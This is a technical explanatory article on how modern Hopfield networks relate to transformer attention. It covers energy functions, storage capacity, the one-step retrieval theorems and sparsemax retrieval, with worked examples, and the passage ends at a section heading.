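# What the correspondence between modern Hopfield networks and transformer attention offers interpretability research

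## What are Hopfield networks and attention, and why compare them?

A Hopfield network is a simple model of associative memory, a system that retrieves stored content from a partial, noisy or related cue. The physicist John Hopfield described it in 1982, and the work earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Attention is a newer operation used in transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. It lets a model draw on earlier words of a text while it processes the current one. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that one update of a modern version of the Hopfield network follows the same formula as attention.

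That result matters to interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. Physicists and mathematicians have studied associative memories for four decades and know a good deal about how many patterns a memory can hold, which patterns it mixes up, and how it recovers the right one from a damaged cue. Some of this knowledge might transfer to language models. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, a tutorial by Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), presents interpreting ordinary AI networks as one of the possibilities that the connection opens up.

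### The 1982 network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) starts with the example of someone who remembers only "& Wannier, (1941)" and wants the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should supply the rest, and an ideal one should do so even if the name is misspelled "Vannier". An associative memory retrieves an item from part of its content, without the address that ordinary computer memory needs.

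Each unit in Hopfield's network is either on (+1) or off (−1). Every pair of units shares a connection of equal strength in both directions. To store a pattern, we strengthen the connection between each pair of units that agree in the pattern and weaken it between each pair that differ. Further patterns add to the same connections, so no single connection holds a readable copy of any pattern. To recall a pattern, we set the units to the cue and let them update one at a time. Each unit sums the states of the others, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of the total.

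What makes this more than a recipe is the energy function, a single number for each state of the network that the updates never increase:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of unit $i$ and $J_{ij}$ is the connection between units $i$ and $j$. The energy is low when most pairs of units are in a combination of states that their connection favours.

A network of seven units with one stored pattern is small enough to follow by hand. It has 21 pairs of units, and if each connection has strength +1 or −1, the energy is the number of pairs that violate the pattern minus the number that fit it. If the cue has two wrong units, ten pairs violate the pattern and eleven fit it, so the energy is −1. The first wrong unit to update flips to its correct value, and the energy drops to −9. When the second wrong unit updates, it also flips, and the energy drops to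 −21. No later update changes anything.

The stored pattern is an attractor, a state the dynamics return to, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. In this example, the basin contains every cue with up to three wrong units, assuming a unit keeps its state when its inputs cancel out. With four or more errors, the network settles into the pattern's mirror image, in which every unit is reversed. The mirror image has the same energy as the pattern, −21, even though it was never stored.

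The energy cannot rise because a flip changes it by twice the product of the unit's old state and its total input, and a unit flips only when those two have opposite signs. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, explains that this proof requires symmetric connections, since otherwise the same energy does not generally exist. The units must also update one at a time, because simultaneous updates can leave the network alternating between two states forever. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the network settles into some stable state, which may not be the right memory. Hopfield also simulated networks with one-way connections. They still settled into stable states, though with more errors, so the lack of an energy function does not by itself rule out memory-like behaviour.

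Stable states that match no stored pattern are called spurious states. Mirror images of stored patterns are harmless. A more troublesome kind can arise when each unit takes the majority value from three stored patterns, giving a state that agrees with each pattern on about three quarters of the units. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored memory, 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest ended very near a memory. Cues that differed from the nearest memory in at most five units reached it more than 90% of the time, but the rate fell to about 20% when they differed in twelve.

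Similar memories also interfere with each other. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made one of them similar to another. When the two differed in 30 units, both usually remained stable. When they differed in 20, they were usually still distinct but had shifted away from the stored patterns, and when they differed in 10, they often merged.

Hopfield's simulations suggested that a network could store about 0.15 patterns per unit before errors became severe. The more familiar figure of 0.138 came later, from a statistical-mechanics analysis by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky. It holds for random, unrelated patterns in a very large network when a small share of wrong units is acceptable. *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) collects results for stricter criteria. By these results, a network of 1,000 units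 holds roughly 72 patterns if any given one must be perfectly stable and roughly 36 if all of them must be, compared with 138 when errors are allowed. A capacity figure therefore means little without its success criterion. Past the 0.138 limit, the energy landscape still has many valleys, but they no longer correspond to the stored patterns.

The 1982 model also differs from earlier linear associative memories in a way that will matter for attention. Linear memories store pairs of inputs and outputs in a matrix and retrieve by multiplication, so a cue that is 60% one input and 40% another yields the same mixture of the two outputs. Given that cue, Hopfield's network will, with high probability, return only the first output, because each unit applies a sharp threshold.

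### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Because layers only add to the stream, information stays in it until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

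*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls this stream a shared memory, in the sense of a workspace. The stream itself has no cue or retrieval rule, so it is not an associative memory in Hopfield's sense.

Retrieval happens in the attention layers, each of which has several heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a query from the residual stream there, and uses the stream to compute a key and a value for each position up to and including that one. It compares the query with each key, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights and writes the result back into the stream. The head in effect copies from a single position when one key matches far better than the others, and mixes values from different positions when the scores are close.

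Elhage and colleagues observed that where a head attends can be studied separately from what it writes, and much later work relies on this separation. The query and key weights combine into one matrix, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights combine into another, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

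Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, the feed-forward part of the transformer, which act on each position separately. In an MLP layer, one matrix reads from the residual stream and activates a set of neurons, and a second matrix writes a vector for each active neuron (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed interpreting these layers, too, as a kind of memory.

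The 1982 Hopfield network runs until it settles, but a transformer with ten layers has to produce its next token after ten layers, whether or not anything has settled.

### How the two lines of work met

Amari, Anderson, Kohonen and Little had all published models of associative memory by the mid-1970s, before Hopfield introduced his. Hopfield's contribution was to treat recall as descent in an energy landscape, which allowed it to be studied with tools from physics. But the model's low capacity seriously limited its practical use. Recognising patterns in images, for example, requires storing many more memories than an image has pixels.

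Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the capacity limit to the shape of the energy. In the classical model, many stored patterns make contributions of similar size, so the best match fails to stand out. They replaced the energy with a steeper one, in which one close match outweighs many partial matches. Capacity then grows as a power of the number of units, rather than in proportion to it. Their smallest demonstration stores the four rows of the truth table for "exclusive or" in a network of three units. The classical energy cannot do this because it assigns the same value to every state. They called the new family of models dense associative memory. They also showed that when such a memory is used to classify images, a single update amounts to a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. This connected the model to deep learning, but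 through something like an MLP layer rather than attention.

Demircigil and colleagues took the steepening to its limit with an exponential function, and proved that the number of storable patterns then grows exponentially with the number of units. Their theorem shows that the network can still correct errors, but the more errors it must correct, the fewer patterns it can store. At the maximum load, the basins shrink to nothing. If a tenth of the units in a cue are wrong, their bound evaluated at 100 units gives almost 100 million patterns, compared with about 14 for the 1982 model. The theorem concerns very large networks, so this figure only indicates scale.

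Attention developed separately from Hopfield networks. Ramsauer and colleagues trace it to the memory networks of 2014, which retrieved whichever stored item had the largest dot product with a query. Later designs replaced that hard choice with a softmax, which made the whole system trainable by gradient methods, and the transformer followed in 2017. Attention therefore involved memory lookup from the start, but it had no energy function.

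Ramsauer and colleagues wanted to use dense associative memories as layers in deep networks, which meant replacing on/off units with continuous values. The update rule they derived for the new model turned out to be the attention operation that transformers already used. Dehghani notes that the match is exact when the stored patterns serve as both keys and values, while a transformer generally computes the two separately and combines attention with many other components. Dehghani accepts calling attention a modern Hopfield update, but does not equate a transformer with the 1982 Hopfield network.

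### What interpretability researchers want from a theory of memory

Elhage and colleagues compare their goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hope this would help explain the safety problems of current models and perhaps anticipate those of future ones. Memory is a natural place to try this because its failures are easy to state but hard to diagnose. Suppose a model names the wrong capital for a country. Training may never have stored the right one, the model may have stored it but confused it with a neighbour's, or something in the prompt may have overridden it. These causes need different repairs, even though they produce the same output.

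Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that it is hard to update or correct what a model has learned without expensive retraining, that models often ignore information in the prompt, and that the parameters can contain conflicting versions of one fact. A useful theory would let an engineer locate a fact, explain why a particular recall failed, and predict what else an intervention will change.

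The Hopfield picture offers a possible answer to each question. A fact would be an attractor. Recall would fail when the network's state slid into the wrong basin or a spurious state, or when the network was overloaded. A small push to the state would fade, but a push across the edge of a basin would change the answer. These ideas are attractive because they make predictions, but those predictions may turn out to be false for language models. Describing a model's mistake as "the wrong basin" is not evidence that the model has basins.

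### Context memory and weight memory

It also matters whether "memory" means what a model learned in training or what its prompt contains. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses capital cities to study conflicts between the two. For example, a model has learned from its training text that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, but the prompt says it is London, and the model has to name the capital.

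The model gets "Warsaw" from weight memory, the content that training has fixed in its parameters, and "London" from context memory, the content held in the keys and values that it computes from the current input. Deleting the false sentence removes "London" from context memory, but "Warsaw" stays in the parameters, available for every other prompt.

The models in that experiment gave one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, so the test isolates the conflict fairly well. Which city a model gives depends partly on how the prompt presents the claim. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports the same kind of conflict in 31 models, and compares a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. The longer passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19 and by as much as 0.57. These behavioural measurements show that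 the prompt can outweigh what a model learned in training, but they don't show which components are responsible or whether anything like an energy governs the outcome.

The identity between attention and the modern Hopfield network concerns memory of the context, since the network's stored patterns are the keys of the current text, which change with each prompt. A head can retrieve London this way by matching its query to the key at "London" and copying the city forward. Warsaw can't be retrieved this way because the word isn't in the prompt and so has no key. The model has to recall such facts from its weights, and the 1982 network is more similar in one respect, because it also stores its memories superimposed in fixed connections. But this similarity doesn't come from the attention formula, so anyone who wants to treat learned facts as attractors needs a separate argument.

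The two kinds of memory feed into each other. Keys and values are computed from the residual stream, which includes what earlier layers have added. If an MLP layer writes information about Warsaw into the stream at the word "Poland", a later head can pick it up just as it would pick up London. So an experimenter who finds a head retrieving "Warsaw" has learned how the fact moved through the model but still has to find out where it was stored.

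## In what exact sense is attention a step of a modern Hopfield network?

If the stored patterns of a modern Hopfield network are an attention head's keys and its starting state is the head's query, one update computes exactly the head's attention weights. The network then uses these weights to average the keys, while the head uses them to average its values, which play no part in the network's energy.

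### From a quadratic energy to an exponential one

Dense associative memories share one form of energy. For $N$ stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a state $s$ of $d$ on/off units, it is

$$E(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i \cdot s)$$

The dot product $x_i \cdot s$, called the overlap, is the number of units on which the state agrees with pattern $i$ minus the number on which it disagrees. $F$ is the interaction function, and when $F(x) = x^2$ the energy is the same as the 1982 energy, up to a constant and a scale factor.

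To update a unit, the network compares the energy with the unit on and with it off, and keeps the setting with lower energy. To a good approximation, each pattern pushes the unit towards its own value with a force equal to the slope of $F$ at that pattern's overlap with the current state. Suppose the state already equals one stored pattern. That pattern has an overlap of $d$, while an unrelated random pattern has an overlap of around $\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. With $F(x) = x^2$, the matching pattern pushes with a force proportional to $d$, and the others push with about $\sqrt{d}$ each in random directions, for a total of about $\sqrt{Nd}$. The noise is therefore about as large as the signal once $N$ is comparable to $d$. With $F(x) = x^3$, the forces grow with the square of the overlap, so the matching pattern contributes about $d^2$ and the others together about $d\sqrt{N}$. Recall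 then breaks down only when $N$ reaches the order of $d^2$. For $F(x) = x^n$ the limit is of the order of $d^{\,n-1}$.

Krotov and Hopfield set the capacity limit at the point where a given unit of a stored pattern has a 0.5% chance of being unstable. The first three rows of the table come from their formula. The last row comes from Demircigil and colleagues' theorem for the exponential function, which applies to very large networks and requires every stored pattern to be perfectly stable.

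| Interaction function | Patterns that $d$ units can hold | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | about $0.15\,d$ | 15 |
| $x^3$ | about $d^2/20$ | 500 |
| $x^4$ | about $d^3/100$ | 10,000 |
| $e^x$ | up to $2^{d/2}$ | $10^{15}$ |

All four figures assume random patterns and a cue without errors. Krotov and colleagues describe the exponential model as combining its $2^{d/2}$ capacity with large basins, but at that load the basins shrink to nothing. *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (2025) finds the same trade-off in a related network, where wider basins lower the load but the capacity still grows exponentially. Capacity also depends on the success criterion, and *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) defines one threshold for retrieving a randomly chosen pattern and another for retrieving all of them.

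### The continuous energy and its update

Ramsauer and colleagues adapted the exponential energy to a state $\xi$ that can be any vector in $d$ dimensions. They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials and added a quadratic term, without which the energy could fall forever as the state grew longer:

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi + \text{constants}$$

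The first term is minus the log-sum-exp function, written $\text{lse}(\beta, X^T\xi)$, where the matrix $X$ has the patterns as its columns. Log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum: it exceeds the largest similarity by at most $\ln N/\beta$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls the smoothing. When $\beta$ is large, the first term is close to minus the best similarity, and the energy near pattern $i$ is roughly

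$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert \xi - x_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

For patterns of equal length, the landscape is a set of round bowls, one centred on each pattern, that meet at smooth ridges. When $\beta$ is small, the smoothing can erase the ridges and leave a single bowl.

The update follows from the gradient. Differentiating log-sum-exp gives each pattern a weight equal to its share of the exponentials, which is the softmax function:

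$$\nabla E(\xi) = \xi - X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T \xi)$$

A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this whole vector from the state. The two copies of $\xi$ cancel, leaving

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi)$$

The new state is an average of the stored patterns, weighted by their similarity to the old one.

A full gradient step on this energy never raises it, although in many other problems a full step can overshoot. The negative log-sum-exp term in the energy is concave, so its tangent at the current state lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing the term with its tangent gives a quadratic that equals the true energy at the current state and is nowhere below it. The update moves to the minimum of this quadratic, which lowers the quadratic by half the squared length of the step. The true energy at the new state is no higher than the quadratic, so it falls by at least as much.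 Ramsauer and colleagues use this construction, the concave-convex procedure, to prove convergence.

### Substituting queries and keys, and adding the values

To get from this update to attention, let the stored patterns be a head's keys $k_1, \dots, k_N$ and let the state be its query $q$. Set $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions of a key. One update then gives

$$q^{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, k_i, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \dots, \frac{q\cdot k_N}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

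The weights $p_i$ are exactly the attention weights, but the head outputs $\sum_i p_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value at position $i$.

Ramsauer and colleagues include the values by multiplying the result of the update by another matrix, which makes each value a linear function of its key. A standard transformer computes the value directly from the residual stream, so the value can contain information that the key lacks. The energy depends on a head's QK matrix but not on its OV matrix, so two heads with the same queries and keys but different values have the same energy landscape, even though they can write entirely different things to the residual stream.

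*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) states that the update matches the whole attention computation for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity. It also shows that the energy can include an output matrix $A$ if $A$ is symmetric and positive definite. Replacing the quadratic term with $\frac{1}{2}\xi^T A^{-1}\xi$ gives the update $\xi^{\text{new}} = AX\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi)$, which descends the new energy. Such a matrix can stretch the retrieved pattern along perpendicular directions but cannot rotate it.

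Some restriction is necessary. For example, a memory could store the four patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, use a large $\beta$, and rotate each retrieved pattern by 90 degrees. A state near $(1,0)$ then goes to $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$, and back to $(1,0)$. No function of the state can fall at every step of a closed loop, so this memory has no Hopfield-style energy. It still retrieves correctly, because each cue returns its paired item.

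*Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) divides retrieval into three steps. The similarity step scores the cue against each stored pattern, the separation step exaggerates the differences between the scores, and the projection step combines stored outputs, weighted by the separated scores. Classical Hopfield networks use the dot product for similarity and leave the scores unchanged, dense associative memories raise them to a power, and the modern Hopfield network applies softmax. If the projection step uses the same patterns as the similarity step, the memory is autoassociative and returns a cleaned-up version of the cue. If it uses a different set, the memory is heteroassociative and returns something linked to the cue.

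Millidge and colleagues conclude that attention is heteroassociative, meaning that it matches the query against the keys but returns the values. This describes a working attention head better than the restoration of a damaged pattern does. For example, a head can find the word "London" through its key and copy information about a city to a later position without turning its query into that key. The Hopfield identity describes the matching, and the values then determine what the head returns.

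### An example with three patterns

Suppose a network stores the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ and starts from the query $(0.8, 0.6)$. The query's similarities to the three patterns are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. At $\beta = 8$, softmax turns these into weights of 0.83, 0.17 and nearly zero. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. The table shows both cases and omits the constants in the energy.

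| Updates | State at $\beta = 8$ | Energy | State at $\beta = 1$ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.60) | −0.32 | (0.80, 0.60) | −1.00 |
| 1 | (0.83, 0.17) | −0.47 | (0.39, 0.41) | −1.14 |
| 2 | (0.995, 0.005) | −0.50 | (0.22, 0.41) | −1.16 |
| Many | (0.9997, 0.0003) | −0.50 | (0.00, 0.44) | −1.17 |

At $\beta = 8$ the network recovers the first pattern almost perfectly after two updates. At $\beta = 1$ the state drifts to a point that resembles none of the three patterns, because the first and third cancel out and leave a weakened copy of the second. The energy falls at every step in both cases, so falling energy does not show that retrieval has succeeded.

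Attention stops after the first update. At $\beta = 8$ the head would output 83% of the first value and 17% of the second, whereas a second Hopfield update would nearly eliminate the second pattern. The keys determine an attractor at $(0.9997, 0.0003)$, but the head never reaches it. The next attention layer does not continue the descent, because it computes new queries and keys and therefore has a different energy function.

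How sharply a real head retrieves depends on the lengths of its queries and keys, which training determines, so $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$ alone doesn't settle which of the two cases the head resembles. Multiplying the query and all the keys by some factor has the same effect on the weights as multiplying $\beta$ by the square of that factor. For example, a head with 64-dimensional keys has $\beta = 1/8$, well below both values in the table, but if its queries and keys have length 8, its weights are the same as if they had length 1 and $\beta$ were 8.

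### What the theorems guarantee

Ramsauer and colleagues prove three kinds of result about the network, each with its own assumptions.

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proves convergence without any assumption about the stored patterns. From any starting state, repeated updates bring the energy to a limit, and the steps shrink to zero. Every point that the states keep returning to is a stationary point of the energy, either a local minimum or a saddle point. If there are only finitely many stationary points at that energy, the state settles at one of them. As with the 1982 network, convergence doesn't guarantee that the state reaches the right one.

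The result on one-step retrieval comes closest to what attention does, and it depends on the separation of the pattern in question:

$$\Delta_i = x_i\cdot x_i - \max_{j\neq i} x_i\cdot x_j$$

This is the pattern's similarity to itself minus its highest similarity to any other pattern. Let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern, and let $r$ be the distance from pattern $i$ to the query or to the nearby fixed point, whichever is larger. After one update, the distance between the new state and the pattern is at most

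$$2(N-1)\,M\,e^{-\beta(\Delta_i - 2rM)}$$

The error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, provided that the query starts close enough for the exponent to be negative. In the three-pattern example, every pattern has a separation of 1. At $\beta = 8$, the bound guarantees that one update brings a query at a distance of 0.04 from $(1,0)$ to within 0.003 of it. The query $(0.8, 0.6)$ is 0.63 away, where the bound is about 33, which is useless because no two patterns are more than 2 apart. The actual error after one update is 0.24. "Retrieval in one update" therefore applies to well-separated patterns and queries that start close to the pattern they should retrieve, and an ordinary-looking query can easily be too far away.

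The basins that the proof establishes are also small. It constructs a sphere of radius $1/(\beta N M)$ around each pattern, about 0.04 in the example, and shows that all states inside a sphere converge to the same fixed point. The radius shrinks as patterns are added. The real basins can be much larger, since the example query started far outside the sphere and still reached the right pattern.

The capacity theorem assumes patterns drawn at random from a sphere of radius $K\sqrt{d-1}$, where $K$ sets how long they are. It counts a pattern as stored if it has its own sphere, separate from the others, in which every state converges to one fixed point. With probability $1-p$, the network can store at least

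$$N \geq \sqrt{p}\; c^{\frac{d-1}{4}}$$

patterns, where $c$ depends mainly on $\beta K^2$. Ramsauer and colleagues give two settings, both with $\beta = 1$ and a failure probability of 0.001. For 20 dimensions and $K = 3$, $c$ is about 3.15, and for 75 dimensions and $K = 1$ it is about 1.37. Put into the formula, these values guarantee only about 7 and 11 patterns. The exponential growth becomes visible when the dimension rises while the other settings stay the same: with $K = 3$, the guarantee climbs from 7 patterns in 20 dimensions to about 1.7 million in 64.

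These are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be higher. They also require vectors with large norms. A head with 64-dimensional keys and the usual $\beta = 1/8$ would need keys with a norm of about 67 for the figure of 1.7 million to apply. Santos and colleagues found a mistake in the proof of a companion theorem about patterns placed as far apart as possible, and repaired it using known results on sphere packing. The mistake does not affect the theorem for random patterns.

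Random patterns are the favourable case because they are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The keys of a text come from related words in related contexts, so whether they are far enough apart in trained models has to be measured.

### Three kinds of fixed point

The state can settle in three ways, depending on how the patterns are arranged and on $\beta$.

If a pattern is well separated from all the others, a fixed point lies very close to it, but not exactly on it, because softmax gives every other pattern a small positive weight. In the example at $\beta = 8$, the fixed point is about 0.0005 from $(1,0)$.

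If several patterns are similar to each other but far from the rest, they can share a metastable state near their average. Suppose the example had a fourth pattern at $(0.98, 0.20)$, about 11 degrees from the first. At $\beta = 8$, a query equal to either of these patterns ends up near $(0.99, 0.10)$, halfway between them, so the result keeps what they have in common but loses the difference. For two patterns of equal length, a distance $\delta$ apart with no others nearby, the shared state splits in two when $\beta\delta^2/4$ exceeds 1, which here requires a $\beta$ of about 100.

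If no pattern is well separated from the others, every starting state converges to a single fixed point near the average of all the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $\beta m^2 < 1$, where $m$ is the largest distance from any pattern to the average. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the three-pattern example at $\beta = 1$ has a single fixed point even though $\beta m^2 = 1.11$.

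One formula lies behind all three cases. A small change in the query changes the result of an update by that change multiplied by

$$J = \beta\,\text{Var}_p[x]$$

where $\text{Var}_p[x]$ is the covariance of the patterns when each counts in proportion to its softmax weight. The update damps small disturbances if the largest eigenvalue of $J$ is below 1. That is the case when nearly all the weight lies on one pattern, and also when the weight is spread over patterns that are close together. It fails when two distant patterns compete for the weight, as they do on the ridge between two bowls. The formula applies to a single update, so it also describes how sensitive a head's average of keys is to its query, even though the head never settles.

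Ramsauer and colleagues used the three kinds of fixed point to classify the heads of trained transformers. Where repeated updates would lead cannot be determined from a head's weights after one step alone. At $\beta = 8$, the example's first set of weights looks like a mixture of two patterns, but repeated updates move the state toward only one of them.

### Why exponential capacity does not mean exponentially many facts

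Modern Hopfield networks can hold exponentially many patterns, but the neuron model in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2020) shows why this capacity does not explain how language models know so much.

They started with a problem of counting. A network of $d$ neurons has at most $d^2$ connections, and a biological connection stores only a few bits. A pattern takes about $d$ bits to describe, so such a network can hold around $d$ unrelated patterns at most. Dense associative memories appear to break this limit. They do so by using interactions among three or more neurons at once, which ordinary connections between pairs cannot provide. Krotov and Hopfield's solution is a second population of neurons. The feature neurons $v$ represent the state, and each memory neuron in the group $h$ stands for one stored pattern. Connections run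 only between the two groups, and their strengths are the entries of the patterns themselves. Without outside input, and with the feature neurons passing on their activity unchanged, the network follows

$$\tau_f \frac{dv}{dt} = X f(h) - v, \qquad \tau_h \frac{dh}{dt} = X^T v - h$$

where $\tau_f$ and $\tau_h$ set how quickly each group responds. If the memory neurons respond very quickly, $h$ is always equal to the similarities $X^T v$. Choosing softmax for their output $f$ then gives

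$$\tau_f\frac{dv}{dt} = X\,\text{softmax}(X^T v) - v$$

with $\beta = 1$. In continuous time the state glides down the energy landscape. A computer approximates this with small steps, and a single step as long as $\tau_f$ gives exactly the attention update. This derivation also removes a weak point in the original one, where taking the logarithm of the energy was an unexplained choice. Other choices for the two groups' outputs yield the 1982 network and the dense associative memories with power or exponential energies. The energy requires the connection from a feature neuron to a memory neuron to be as strong as the one leading back, which Krotov and Hopfield acknowledge is not biologically realistic.

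This model can never store more patterns than it has memory neurons. For an interaction function $x^n$, its capacity is on the order of $d^{\,n-1}$ or the number of memory neurons, whichever is smaller. The large capacities come from adding neurons and connections, each of which holds no more information than before.

For an attention head, the memory neurons correspond to the positions it can attend to. A head reading the last token of a 1,000-token prompt has 1,000 keys, each of which is a stored pattern. It computes every key explicitly and compares the query with each one. The exponential theorem concerns how crowded the key space can become before patterns lose their own fixed points, and does not mean that the head stores more patterns. Storing exponentially many facts this way would take exponentially many keys, and therefore an exponentially large prompt or set of parameters.

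*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a design that avoids the limit of one pattern per memory neuron. With a suitable activation function, the number of stored memories grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. But Krotov and Hopfield's counting argument still applies. A limited number of connections cannot specify exponentially many independent memories, so the memories must be related in some way. Softmax attention does not benefit from this result because it has one key per position.

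High capacity is also a poor guide to performance with poor cues. Millidge and colleagues point out that a memory that picks the pattern with the highest similarity has unlimited capacity in theory, since a stored pattern used as a cue always retrieves itself. As the number of patterns grows, however, the basins become tiny, and retrieval is limited by how well the similarity measure can match a damaged cue to its original pattern. They report that the modern Hopfield network often retrieves poorly from corrupted or noisy cues despite its exponential capacity. In their experiments, Euclidean or Manhattan distance gave more robust retrieval than the dot product on many tasks. An attention head that used either distance would no longer compute standard attention.

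### Sparse attention and exact retrieval

Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, which is why the modern Hopfield network returns a pattern only approximately. Santos and colleagues study alternatives that can assign zero weights. The energy of their Hopfield-Fenchel-Young networks has two parts. One determines how similarities become weights, and the other determines how the weighted average of the stored patterns is then transformed. The 1982 network, the dense associative memories and the modern Hopfield network are all special cases. With a suitable second part, the energy also gives an update followed by layer normalisation, the rescaling step that transformers use to keep activations in a fixed range.

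The best-known sparse alternative is sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from the scores and sets anything negative to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to one. If the best score is ahead of all the others by at least 1, it receives the entire weight. Santos and colleagues call this required lead the margin. For sparsemax, a pattern outside the convex hull of the others, meaning that no average of them can reproduce it, is an exact fixed point if its separation is at least $1/\beta$. A query retrieves it perfectly in one update if

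$$q\cdot x_i - q\cdot x_j \geq \frac{1}{\beta} \quad \text{for every other pattern } x_j$$

In the three-pattern example, the query's highest similarity exceeds the next highest by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At $\beta = 8$ the required lead is 0.125, so sparsemax returns exactly $(1,0)$ in a single update, where softmax stopped at $(0.83, 0.17)$. If the patterns have equal length, exact retrieval is also guaranteed for every query within a certain distance of a pattern. In the example that distance is 0.44, about ten times the radius that the softmax proof establishes. The network keeps its exponential capacity under this stricter definition of retrieval, again for random or well-spaced patterns on a sphere.

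Sparsity does not help when $\beta$ is too low. For the same query at $\beta = 1$, sparsemax gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The resulting state, $(0.6, 0.4)$, is a mixture of two patterns and an exact fixed point. Retrieving the first pattern from this query in one step requires $\beta \geq 5$.

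## Do trained transformers meet the conditions of the energy picture?

Trained transformers only partly meet the conditions. A Hopfield network repeats one update on one state while its stored patterns stay fixed. A transformer takes a single step per attention layer, adds the result to the state instead of replacing it, and applies value and output matrices that are not in the energy function. It also runs many heads at once, normalises its vectors, often rotates queries and keys by position, uses different weights in every layer, and has MLP layers between its attention layers. Some of these differences are harmless, but others rule out an energy function for the whole model.

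How much these conditions matter depends on which of two claims is being made. The weaker claim is that a head's update lowers an energy for one token while the other tokens stay fixed. The stronger claim is that updating all the tokens together, layer by layer, lowers an energy they share.

### One token in a fixed context

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, work out when the weaker claim holds. Hold the residual-stream vectors $h_1, \dots, h_i$ fixed, and let a separate vector $x$, which starts at $h_i$, be the state. Let $A = W_Q^T W_K$ be a head's QK matrix and $B = W_O^T W_V$ its OV matrix. The head scores position $j$ by $x^T A h_j$, which suggests the energy

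$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{j\leq i} e^{\beta\, x^T A h_j}$$

This is the modern Hopfield energy with stored patterns $A h_j$ and no quadratic term. Let $g$ be the negative gradient of this energy at $h_i$, and $u$ the vector that the head actually adds to the stream. With attention weights $p_j$, they are

$$g = \sum_{j\leq i} p_j\, A h_j, \qquad u = \sum_{j\leq i} p_j\, B h_j$$

If $B = A$, the two vectors are equal, and the head takes exactly one gradient step of size 1. Xu and colleagues meet this condition by tying the weights, with $W_K = W_V$ and $W_Q = W_O$. Tying is stricter than necessary, since only the products $A$ and $B$ have to be equal. In *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition, up to a constant factor, from the formula for free energy in physics.

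An approximate match can also be enough. The energy is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at the starting point, and therefore

$$E(h_i + u) \leq E(h_i) - g\cdot u$$

Any write that has a positive dot product with $g$ lowers the energy, however large the write is. Such a write adds more of what the head was matching on, so the head would find a better match if it ran again on the same keys. Many useful heads don't need to do this. For example, a head can match on a word's grammatical role and copy the word's meaning. If the stream stores the two in unrelated directions, $g\cdot u$ is close to zero, and we can learn almost nothing from the energy about what the head wrote.

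A falling energy is also weak evidence on its own. A write in a random direction has a positive dot product with $g$ half the time, so by the inequality it lowers the energy at least half the time.

### What the other differences cost

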